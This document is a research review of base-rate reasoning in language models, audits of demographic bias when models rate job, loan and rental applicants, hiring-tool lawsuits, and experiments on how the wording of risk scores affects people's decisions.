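Language models lose marks on some tests for ignoring a group rate and on others for using one. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a question about John, picked at random from 995 nurses and 5 doctors. He has a nice house in a fancy neighbourhood, speaks well and invests a lot of time in his career. He sounds like a doctor, but he is more likely to be a nurse unless this description is at least 199 times as common among doctors as among nurses.

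*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used short stories about people from different social groups. Some stories leave out the information needed to answer the question, so the correct response is "Cannot be determined". GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 gave this response between 83% and 91% of the time. This scoring rule and the one for John's question are both reasonable, because John's question states a rate and these stories do not. To do well on both tests, a model has to recognise from the wording which kind of answer the question calls for.

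A general instruction to avoid bias can therefore improve answers to one kind of question and worsen answers to another. Huang and colleagues found that such instructions raised accuracy on the questions about social groups by about 6 percentage points but lowered it by about 4 points on problems of judgement, which include base-rate problems.

### Evidence on newer models

Larger and newer models seem to reason better about probability in general. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave several families of models ten questions on which people tend to form mistaken beliefs. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered all ten. However, their question on base-rate neglect was the "Linda problem", which asks whether a woman described as politically active is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is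 also a feminist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first option must be at least as likely, and a model can answer correctly without using any base rate. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, are less optimistic, and list base-rate neglect among the biases that researchers continue to find in successive generations of models.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports tests of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In each story, someone in authority accuses a student or an employee of breaking a rule. The facts are evenly balanced, so a model that leans towards one verdict is probably relying on the person's role. Earlier research had found that people rely more on stereotypes when angry and less when sad, but steering the models towards either emotion made little difference to their verdicts. *Sparks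 of Rationality* suggests that instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and suit human preferences, may have weakened the effect of emotional cues. However, the test measured how much the answers changed with emotion, so the models could have relied on a person's role to the same extent whatever the emotion.

A model's own beliefs about a group may also be wrong. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compares what people and models expect members of different social groups to see in an ambiguous stimulus. People exaggerated real differences between the groups, while the models produced stereotypes that did not match how members of those groups had responded.

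Much of the research published in 2026 still tests models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may answer these questions differently, so users can't rely on the specific percentages.

### What a user can infer from an answer

GPT-4o by itself produced most of these patterns. A stated rate of 25% barely affected its answer when Jason fitted a stereotype, yet it used an unstated rate when asked whether the man or the woman was the doctor. When both had performed surgery, it rated them equally likely to be the doctor every time. It refused to estimate how many nurses perform surgery until the researchers said a guess would do. A single answer about one person therefore doesn't show whether the model used a base rate, or which one.

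A user who knows the relevant rate can check whether the model uses it by stating it in the prompt, asking for a step-by-step calculation, and then repeating the question with a different rate and the same description. If the rate goes from 25% to 75%, the odds should rise ninefold. If the answer hardly changes, it mostly reflects how well the person fits a type, and the user shouldn't treat it as a probability. This check doesn't work when the user has no rate to give, which is also when the model is most likely to supply its own.

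## Language models that score job, loan and rental applicants

An employer who asks a language model to rate a job applicant usually has no base rate to put in the prompt, but the model may still treat the applicant differently because of race or sex. A single rating will not reveal this, so researchers test models with applications identical except for a group marker, such as a name or a stated race. If changing the marker consistently changes the rating, the model is responding to it.

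These ratings rest on even less evidence than a credit score. The invented lender's 40% came from 200 loans with known outcomes. When a chatbot gives a loan application 76 out of 100, nobody has counted how many earlier applicants with a 76 repaid. There is no group rate for that score, so a loan officer would be wrong to read it as a 76% chance of repayment.

### Choosing between two résumés

Economists and sociologists have long tested human employers by sending out made-up applications and counting the replies. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) adapted this method to test 29 language models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. They used public labour statistics to create 100 candidates for each occupation. Each candidate's résumé came in eight versions, which stated whether the person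 was a man or a woman, Black or white, and disabled or not. Each model then chose between two résumés for the same job, 70,800 times in all.

The two résumés always came from different candidates, so they differed in qualifications too. The researchers separated the influences with a regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose }i)}{P(\text{choose }j)}=\sum_d\beta_d\,\Delta d_{ij}+X_{ij}'\delta+\lambda\,\Delta p_{ij}$$

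Here $i$ and $j$ are the two candidates and $\Delta d_{ij}$ is the difference in a group label, such as woman or man. $X_{ij}$ holds the differences in education, experience and skills, and $\Delta p_{ij}$ records which résumé came first. The weights $\beta_d$, $\delta$ and $\lambda$ measure how much each affects the choice. If the candidates differ only in sex, the odds that the model chooses the woman are $e^{\beta}$.

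For the 20 instruction-tuned models, $\beta$ was 0.119 for women. That gives odds of 1.13 to 1, so the models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. The table compares the models with human employers, using a review of 169 earlier experiments.

| Group | Models: how often chosen | Models: wins in 100 contests with an otherwise identical candidate | Human employers: positive replies |
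|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 13% more | 53 | 4% more |
| Black candidates, compared with white | 8% more | 52 | 32% fewer |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 6% less | 48 | 41% fewer |

All 20 instruction-tuned models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. The advantage for women was worth about as much as an extra year of education, and the advantage for Black candidates about as much as an extra eight months. Some models favoured candidates with disabilities, while others favoured candidates without them.

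The comparison with people is rough. Human employers could reply to both applicants or to neither, whereas the models had to pick one. The human figures also depend on the experiments used. A large study of major American companies found a gap of about 9% between Black and white applicants, not 32%. Even so, the models' racial gap runs in the opposite direction from the human gap under either figure.

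### What the further training changed

Wang and colleagues also tested nine pre-trained models, which had learned from ordinary text but had not gone through instruction tuning. They compared ten matched pairs, each made up of an instruction-tuned model and the pre-trained model it started from. Instruction tuning increased the advantage for women by 396% (from about 3% to 13%), the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152% (from about 3% to 8%).

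Much of this "amplification" may come from the models learning to choose between candidates at all, since qualifications explained almost none of the pre-trained models' choices. Further training multiplied the weights on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5, the weights on being a woman or Black by about five, and the weight on disability by about 2.5. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only modestly, and the disability penalty shrank.

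One pattern the researchers found behind the choices was that the models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit than others for the same general skills, and gave women and Black candidates more credit for the same work experience. For someone with average qualifications, further training raised the odds of selection through this extra credit by about 15% for women, 6% for Black candidates and 4% for disabled candidates.

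The other pattern was a larger penalty for missing information. Some candidates had no work experience, so their résumés had no job descriptions that the model could use to judge their skills. Further training reduced the odds for these candidates by an additional 5% to 7% if they belonged to one of the three groups.

Both patterns resemble the statistical discrimination in Phelps's model. The language models scored candidates as if all three groups had lower averages, but responded more strongly to evidence of skill. Human evaluators can do the same, for example if they think a member of a disadvantaged group must be especially able to have earned the same credentials. Disabled candidates got the smallest reward and the largest penalty, which helps explain why only they were worse off overall.

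The cause may lie in the training examples. Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. Examples that argued for equal treatment of disabled people were 34% less common than those about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not retrain the model with a different mix of examples to see whether its choices changed.

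### Three points out of a hundred

Asking a model to rate one applicant is a simpler test than asking it to choose between two résumés. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate applicants for a $10,000 loan, a job as an operations manager and a one-bedroom flat. Each prompt described the applicant as young or old, Black or white, a man or a woman, a citizen of a Western or non-Western country, and with or without an undergraduate degree, which makes 32 possible applicants. All other facts, such as a credit score of 680 for the loan, stayed the same. Each model rated each applicant ten times for each purpose, for a total of 17,280 ratings.

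| Change in the applicant | Loan | Job | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Black instead of white | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Degree instead of no degree | +1.5 | +2.1 | +1.2 |
| Old instead of young | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Black woman with a degree instead of white man without one | +2.9 | +3.7 | +3.6 |

All the figures are points on a scale from 0 to 100. White men without degrees had the lowest average rating for all three purposes, and Black women with degrees had the highest.

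Education explains part of the 3.7-point gap between these two groups, and an employer can have good reasons to value a degree, so the gap is not all racial or sexual bias. Adding the separate effects of race and sex suggests that a Black woman would score about 1.5 points more than a white man with the same education for the loan or the job, and 2.3 points more for the flat. These differences are the hardest to defend. Results also varied between models, and Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, gave Black applicants lower loan ratings than white applicants.

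Whether a gap of a few points matters depends on how someone uses the ratings. In the job test, white men without degrees averaged 92.7 and Black women with degrees averaged 96.4. An employer who interviewed everyone with at least 80 would treat typical members of both groups alike, but a cut-off of 95 would fall between their averages. Chupilkin therefore does not claim that the gaps reduce anyone's access to jobs, loans or housing.

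### Why the gaps need not be base rates

These experiments give little support to the defence that a model only reflects base rates. Neither compared the models' choices with real employees' performance or real borrowers' repayment. Most of the models also favoured Black applicants, even though the text that models learn from describes a world in which employers have often rejected them. The hiring models favoured women, whereas models in the previous section started by assuming that the man was the doctor.

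The results for disability also count against this defence. Wang and colleagues found that the penalty for disabled candidates was larger in occupations with more disabled workers. If models matched candidates to the people who usually do a job, the penalty should be smaller in those occupations.

These findings don't prove that the models are wrong about the groups. If Black applicants face more obstacles, those who reach a given level of education and experience might be more able on average than white applicants with the same credentials, and giving them extra credit would then rest on an accurate belief. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' beliefs are accurate, and Chupilkin leaves open what causes the rating gaps. Testing whether the beliefs are accurate would require data on how people from different groups with the same résumé later perform.

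An accurate belief would not settle whether an employer may act on it, as the *Manhart* ruling on pensions showed.

### Clues that survive when the label is gone

Real applications rarely state race, so a model's response to the word "Black" may be a poor guide to how it treats Black applicants. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English, without mentioning race. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and judged them more harshly in criminal cases, as Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*.

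Ullasci and colleagues repeated part of this work with 15 pairs of sentences and three newer models. When they made Claude Haiku 4.5 decide whether each writer was a software engineer or a janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 African American English sentences and 8 of the 15 standard ones. Llama 3.2 chose janitor for three of the African American English sentences and one of the standard ones, and Phi-4 Mini chose it for two of each. Telling the models to ignore dialect reduced the gap for Claude but widened it for Llama, by the researchers' measure, which used another language model as the judge.

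Fifteen pairs are too few to estimate how common the problem is. The sentences in some pairs also differed in more than dialect. In one pair, the writer is "exhausted" in the standard sentence and "tired as hell" in the other. An employer might react to the swearing in either dialect.

Résumés without names can still reveal an applicant's ethnicity and gender. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. One version mentioned Mandarin and Hokkien, for example, and another mentioned Malay and volunteering at a mosque. The 18 models tested identified the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity, but the models needed the activities, volunteering and hobbies to identify gender.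 Human volunteers did about as well, so résumés like these would not hide much from a recruiter.

When models compared each version with the original résumé, the extra details produced an average gap of about 6.5 percentage points between the win rates of the most and least successful groups. Chinese men generally did best, while Indian and Malay candidates did worst. Asking models to explain their choices slightly increased the average gap, though the effect varied by model.

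The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so the gaps do not estimate discrimination against real applicants. A robotics club may also be relevant to some jobs. But in a follow-up test of four models, language skills alone made a difference. The version suggesting a Chinese candidate won most often, even though none of the jobs required Chinese.

A model may also guess a person's group when the text contains no clue. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to infer who had written neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The guesses leaned heavily towards white, urban and well-educated writers, and usually towards men. The prompts asked for a guess, so this does not prove that models silently make one when they rate applicants.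 Still, an application that gives no sign of the applicant's group may not be a neutral point of comparison.

### Different clues, different verdicts

Researchers often treat names, dialects and explicit labels as interchangeable signals of race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts in which people asked for advice about health, pay or the law. They signalled the user's race or gender through names, earlier conversations or explicit labels, and used dialect as an additional signal of race.

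The type of clue affected the models' responses more than the user's group did. Responses to Black and white users with the same type of clue had a correlation of about 0.98, while responses to the same group with different types of clue had a correlation of about 0.66. The researchers tested three models on three kinds of advice, and in eight of the nine combinations at least two clues led to opposite conclusions about which race did better. An audit that used only one type of clue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of clues about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

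The majority is not necessarily right, and these models were advising users rather than rating applicants. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about the two large American audits. Both relied on explicit labels, so their results cannot show that the same models would favour a Black applicant whose race they could only infer from a name or way of writing.

The disagreement arises partly because models do not always recognise the intended group. GPT-5.2 identified users as Black 99% of the time from an explicit label, but only about 10% of the time from dialect. Wording can also affect the result when a model does not identify the user's race. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models.

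Some apparent bias may be general instability. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, studied software that ranks résumés by how closely they match a job advertisement. When they changed the name on a top-five résumé to suggest a different race or gender, it dropped out of the top five nearly half the time. But trivial edits, such as a few typing errors or missing line breaks, sometimes had about as much effect. Auditors therefore need to compare the effect of a racial marker with that of an irrelevant change. Instability is less likely to explain the American audits' results, because random changes would not favour the same groups in nearly every model.

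### When a person makes the final choice

Employers often say that software only advises and a person decides. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this safeguard by asking 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. A simulated AI system gave them recommendations that favoured a particular racial group to varying degrees.

People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, people followed them up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could be influenced by them. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status.

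The participants had little reason to reject the advice, since the researchers had controlled the quality of the résumés. A recruiter who sees a clear difference between two candidates might resist more. Participants also saw only a few candidates at a time, so they could not easily notice that the system kept favouring one group. A recruiter who fills one vacancy has the same problem, and can spot an absurd recommendation but not a preference that appears only across hundreds of reasonable ones.

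### What changes when an employer uses a tool

By holding everything else constant, a laboratory audit can show that a marker causes a model to change its answer, but it cannot show how many people miss out on a job as a result. That depends on the employer's prompt and cut-off, the other applicants, and whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications. A commercial product may also combine a language model with other software, or not use one at all.

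For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained data on 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applications went through pymetrics, a company that scores people on how they play online games. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database, and it recommended anyone who scored above 0.5. The score therefore measures how similarly an applicant plays to people who already have the job, not how well the applicant would do it.

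American regulators use the four-fifths rule to identify hiring practices that may be discriminatory. A practice has adverse impact if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is too large to be chance. Across all positions, the pymetrics tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, so it passed with a ratio of 0.90.

An overall pass can hide failures in particular jobs. Bana, one of the researchers, explained the problem with warehouse and finance jobs, as Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. These invented figures show how it works:

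| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate as a share of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 140% |
| Finance | 35 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 64% |
| Both together | 105 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 100% |

The combined figures look equal, but the finance job fails the test for Black applicants and the warehouse job fails it for white applicants. When Bommasani and colleagues checked real positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 5.3% and 15%. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but its guidance allows vendors to pool data from several employers, which can hide adverse impact in individual positions.

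The records show unequal outcomes but, unlike a laboratory audit, not why they occurred. The games do not ask about race, and Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers do not yet know what causes the gaps. The researchers also did not test whether the games predict success at work. If the games do not, the tool puts some groups at a disadvantage for no benefit.

The researchers also examined whether the same people fail everywhere because employers share one vendor. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. One cause is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so playing badly on one day can affect every application in that period.

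Some of this pattern would appear even without a shared vendor, because weaker applicants tend to fail in more places. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an experiment that sent résumés of deliberately similar quality to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment looked independent, as one would expect when applicants differ so little. A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected applicants were not simply unemployable. When the researchers had nearly 500 of the vendor's models score 939 applicants, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them.

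### The Workday and Eightfold lawsuits

Applicants who suspect a hiring tool of bias have to connect it to their own rejections. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him.

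Workday's defence is similar to SCHUFA's. It says that it only sells software and that its customers decide whom to reject. The judge, Rita Lin, has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal law because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves, as Dunham reports. She has also allowed claims under California law to continue because Workday is based there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). Neither ruling decides whether the software discriminated.

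The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join together, and more than 15,000 have. The plaintiffs also want to represent applicants nationwide who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse that request and to break up the existing group of people with age claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that she will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

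To belong to the age group, a person must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday argues that the overwhelming majority have no evidence of this. Its customers choose whether to switch the features on and how to configure them. Workday adds that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and almost 500 that did not.

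The last point shows that a rejection by itself is poor evidence of bias, since most applications fail with or without AI. But it does not show that the software is unbiased, because applicants rejected by both kinds of employer could still be rejected more often by those that used the feature. Testing for age bias would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants of different ages. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include age, and their expert did not analyse age.

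The case against Eightfold, another hiring software company, avoids this problem because it does not depend on proving bias. In January 2026 two job applicants sued the company in California, alleging that it compiled reports on applicants and scored how well they suited a job without telling them. They argue that these reports fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that requires American lenders to disclose credit scores, and that applicants should be able to see and correct them. Eightfold says it uses information that applicants or its customers provide and does not scrape social media.

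If the applicants win, people could find out that a company had scored them and correct mistakes such as a missing job. But like Loomis, they would have more trouble disputing the score itself.

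## Experiments on wording and labels

If Eightfold's applicants win the right to see their scores, the wording beside each score will affect how they and employers interpret it. A label can be meant to help readers understand a score, rely on it less, or make better decisions. Achieving one of these aims doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a reader who ignores a useful score may make worse decisions, and a reader who fully understands a 20% risk may still not know whether to detain someone. Most experiments on wording have measured only one or two of these effects.

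### Twenty patients out of a hundred

In the best-known experiments, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judged whether a patient would become violent after leaving a psychiatric hospital. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) report sending a questionnaire to all 1,487 members of a professional academy, 409 of whom replied. They found that clinicians thought a patient more dangerous when they read the risk as a count of people rather than a percentage.

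*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) reports a comparison of two ways to word the same risk. Some clinicians read an expert's estimate that "20 out of every 100 patients similar to Mr. Jones" would commit a violent act. Others read that patients similar to Mr. Jones had a 20% chance of doing so. Of those who read the count, 41% refused to discharge Mr. Jones, compared with 21% of those who read the percentage.

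The experiment compared a count with a percentage. Both versions refer to similar patients, so it did not test whether mentioning a group makes a difference. Follow-up studies suggested that the percentage made people imagine one patient who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while the count made them picture frightening scenes of violent patients. Slovic and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over a bowl with 1 in 10, although they knew the odds were worse. They could easily picture the seven winning beans and gave too little weight to the other 93.

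A count makes it clear that the figure describes a group, which readers of a risk score need to know, but here it also made clinicians stricter. The experiment cannot show whether they were right to be stricter. Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% risk of violence and each sees a different clinician. With the count, clinicians would keep about 41 patients in hospital, of whom 8 would have been violent and 33 would not. With the percentage, they would keep about 21, of whom 4 would have been violent and 17 would not. Whether stopping four more violent patients justifies keeping 16 more who would not have been violent is a moral question.

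The answer form also affects the number assessors give. Slovic and colleagues found that clinicians gave lower probabilities when the answer scale offered more choices at the low end, and teaching them how to make such judgements did not remove the effect. A "10%" from one clinic and a "20%" from another could therefore differ partly because the clinics use different forms.

### Court staff who did not react to the wording

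Later studies found weaker effects or none. *Communicating violence risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Stating the risk as a count and describing violence vividly both led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. The researchers had expected vividness to matter if mental pictures explained the original result, so the finding partly supports that explanation. It also suggests that the effect depends on the reader.

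Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial risk assessment, release recommendations, and racial bias*, gave invented cases to 246 people who work in pretrial courts. The cases presented the risk as a probability or a count, and described either the chance of success or the chance of failure. Neither choice changed the recommendations overall. Court staff were more likely to recommend release with conditions, rather than without them, when a white defendant's risk was high than when it was low. Zottola and colleagues found no such difference for Black defendants.

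These results may differ from those of the hospital experiments because the readers had different jobs or because the outcome was different. Court staff choose among release conditions every day, and a missed court date is harder to picture than a possible murder. The racial result is more troubling for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with better wording, because it means staff used the same information differently for different people.

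Giving a range instead of a single figure did not change release decisions either. Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, asked 298 American judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers to decide on release in hypothetical cases. Some saw a single risk of 30%, 40% or 50%, and others saw a range of 30–50%. Participants either interpreted the value in their own way or made up their own criteria for risk, so the precision of the number may have had little influence on their decisions.

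Research outside the courts has produced similar results. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for European food safety experts, reviews three studies that found no significant difference in how large a risk seemed when people saw a range instead of a single probability. A range can still be worth printing because it is true, but it should not be expected to make readers more careful.

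### "Medium risk" without a number

Words such as "medium risk" cause a more consistent problem. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, 2019) tested several ways of presenting a defendant's risk on 155 people who had served on criminal juries. When the expert gave only the category "medium risk", or only the defendant's treatment needs, participants severely overestimated the chance of violence. Giving them a numerical estimate lowered their own estimates. Adding examples of base rates or visual aids to the number made no further difference.

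This is good evidence that a number helps people understand a risk, but correcting the former jurors' large misunderstanding did not change their choices about sentencing and release, which were the same in every group. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* concludes that experts should present risk in more than one format, including an objective estimate.

People also disagree about where a band should begin. For *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) held discussions with 13 participants from a larger experiment on RisCanvi, a risk tool used in Catalonia's prisons. The criminology students and prison professionals considered a reoffending risk above 30% high, while some of the data scientists did not consider even 50% high. If one of those data scientists had labelled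 a 45% risk "medium", a prison psychologist could have taken it to mean a risk below 30%.

Part of the disagreement is about values. Whoever calls a risk "high" has decided how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime, and the reader usually cannot see that decision. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (2026) warns that low, medium and high bands can also hide differences between people and make a tool less well calibrated.

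It is harder to show that numbers lead to better forecasts. In the main experiment, Portela and colleagues asked 609 people to estimate the chance that released prisoners would return to prison for a violent crime. Most were members of the public recruited online, and 68 were data scientists, criminologists and other specialists. For each of 11 cases, participants read 23 facts and made an estimate. Everyone except a control group then saw the tool's prediction and could revise their estimate.

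The researchers measured accuracy by how often a reoffender got a higher estimate than a non-reoffender; guessing would score 0.50. In the first round, people who saw the tool's prediction only as a category ended with an accuracy of 0.62, and people who saw a category and a number ended with 0.61. That difference is too small to show that categories make people more accurate, though Portela and colleagues list this among their main findings. The tool scored only 0.61 on those cases, so people could learn little from it in either format.

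The second round used a more accurate selection of predictions and compared a probability with a rank relative to other prisoners, the kind of number COMPAS gives. People who saw the probability ended with 0.67 and people who saw the rank with 0.62. The difference favours probabilities but was not statistically significant.

### Reasons that make a group figure look personal

Notices often list the facts behind a score, which can change how personal the number seems even when the number stays the same. In one American experiment, people eligible for jury service used a statistical estimate of the risk of violence to decide whether to commit someone to an institution. Some saw three of the risk factors behind the estimate and others saw six. The longer list changed how likely participants were to apply the estimate to the person and made the group figure seem more relevant to the case, but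 only among those who were less comfortable with numbers.

Showing readers three extra factors does not make a group rate more individual if the tool was already using those factors. Readers learn more about how the tool chose the group, which is useful, but they may feel they have learned more about the person. American credit refusals, which give reasons but no group rate, could easily have this effect, though the experiment did not test credit notices.

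An explanation can also lead readers to mistake hypothetical facts for real ones. Researchers asked eight sitting state judges in the United States to think aloud while using a pretrial risk tool that showed how its output would change if some fact about the defendant were different. At first the judges thought these changes were real. Once they understood that they were hypothetical, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the defendant as he was. This is a very small sample. The CJEU has suggested this kind of explanation for people refused credit, and it may be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change than to an official who has to decide.

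### What people expect of a computer

A label such as "AI assessment" identifies the source of a score. *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) reported six experiments, with a total of 2,664 American participants, on what people assume when they learn that a computer is judging a case.

Researchers have adapted a puzzle from the psychologist Gary Wells about a bus that kills a woman's dog. Some people learn that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in the area. Others learn that a witness, who is right 80% of the time, saw a blue bus. In Wells's study, both sets of people thought it equally likely that a blue bus was responsible, but those who learned of the witness were much more willing to find the company guilty. People accepted the group figure as a probability but hesitated to punish anyone because of it.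 A label such as "group estimate" would appeal to this hesitation.

English and colleagues asked participants to predict what a human judge and an autonomous computer would decide. In the first four experiments, each with 234 to 317 people, participants expected both judges to convict more readily on a witness than on the share of buses. They also expected the computer to convict more readily than the human with either type of evidence. In the second experiment, participants rated the likelihood of conviction at 5.3 out of 7 for the computer, 4.6 for a human judge and 4.4 for themselves.

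The fifth experiment, with 707 people, replaced the bus with a taxi that had either run a woman over or rushed her to hospital. Participants thought the computer more willing than the human to act on the evidence, especially when the decision was to punish the company rather than reward it. This time they expected the human judge to give more weight to a witness than to the share of taxis, but the computer to treat the two kinds of evidence alike. The sixth experiment found the same pattern and showed that the cartoon pictures used in the first four had prevented it from appearing.

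The expectation that computers treat group statistics and evidence about a person alike is not very firm, since adding a cartoon can make it disappear. It still suggests a weakness in the label "AI assessment", because readers with this expectation can't tell from the label which kind of evidence a score is based on. However, English and colleagues measured predictions about imaginary judges, not how people use a computer's output.

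People also judge the same result differently depending on whether they are told it came from a model or a person. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed participants profiles of loan applicants with assessments of whether each would repay, and attributed the assessments to either a statistical model or a human analyst. In half of the conditions, the assessments were biased against women. Participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret than the analyst, although their predictions were identical. The difference appeared as soon as participants saw one mistake, and it was larger when the mistakes were biased. Participants judged a biased analyst about as favourably as an unbiased model.

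The word "algorithm" can make people think less of a score for reasons unrelated to its quality, but it doesn't necessarily make them rely on the score less. In the University of Washington hiring experiment, even people who thought the AI's recommendations were poor could be influenced by them. An employer who labels a score "AI-generated" to make recruiters cautious may therefore find that they still follow it, even though they distrust it.

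Some legal scholars think officials follow algorithms partly to avoid blame. Researchers tested whether this works by asking representative samples of Americans to read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. People blamed the judge about 9% more when an algorithm had recommended probation than when the judge had decided alone, but in a further sample there was no difference. The public does not seem to accept an algorithm's recommendation as an excuse, although a judge who believes otherwise may still defer to the score.

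### Hedges and standing disclaimers

Language models can hedge in the answer itself. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They relied less on wrong answers, but still did so to some extent. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

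Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied whether readers can tell how reliable a model's answer is. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

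These hedges worked in tests where each question had a correct answer, but they are harder to apply to a score about a person. If a model writes "I'm not sure, but this applicant has a 40% chance of default", the reader may take the hedge to mean that the applicant might repay, which the 40% already expresses. The hedge could properly mean that the true rate for similar applicants might be 30% or 50%, or that the model had no data on similar applicants. A chatbot that rates a loan application at 76 out of 100 has no such data, so "I'm not sure" greatly understates its uncertainty.

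A standing disclaimer, such as a line under every answer warning that AI can make mistakes, also cannot help anyone decide which outputs to doubt, because it is the same for every case. Consistent with this, the *Loomis* warning did not improve people's judgements when it was tested. But in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the wording varied with the model's confidence, so it gave readers some information about each answer.

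Nobody appears to have published the most obvious test, calling the same score for the same person an "estimate", a "prediction" or an "assessment". Existing experiments change the format of the number, its supposed source or the warning that accompanies it. "Estimate" is the more accurate word, but there is no direct evidence that it changes how people read a score. A useful test would ask readers how many of 100 people with that score would have the outcome, record how far the score moved their own judgement, and use past cases to check whether their judgement became more accurate.

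The table sorts the main results by aim. An empty cell means only that the experiment's main result lies elsewhere.

| Experiment | What differed | Understanding | Reliance or decisions | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic and colleagues | Count or percentage | Risk seemed higher with a count | More refusals to discharge | |
| Zottola and colleagues | Count or probability, success or failure | | No overall difference | |
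| Rodriguez and colleagues | Single figure or range | | No difference | |
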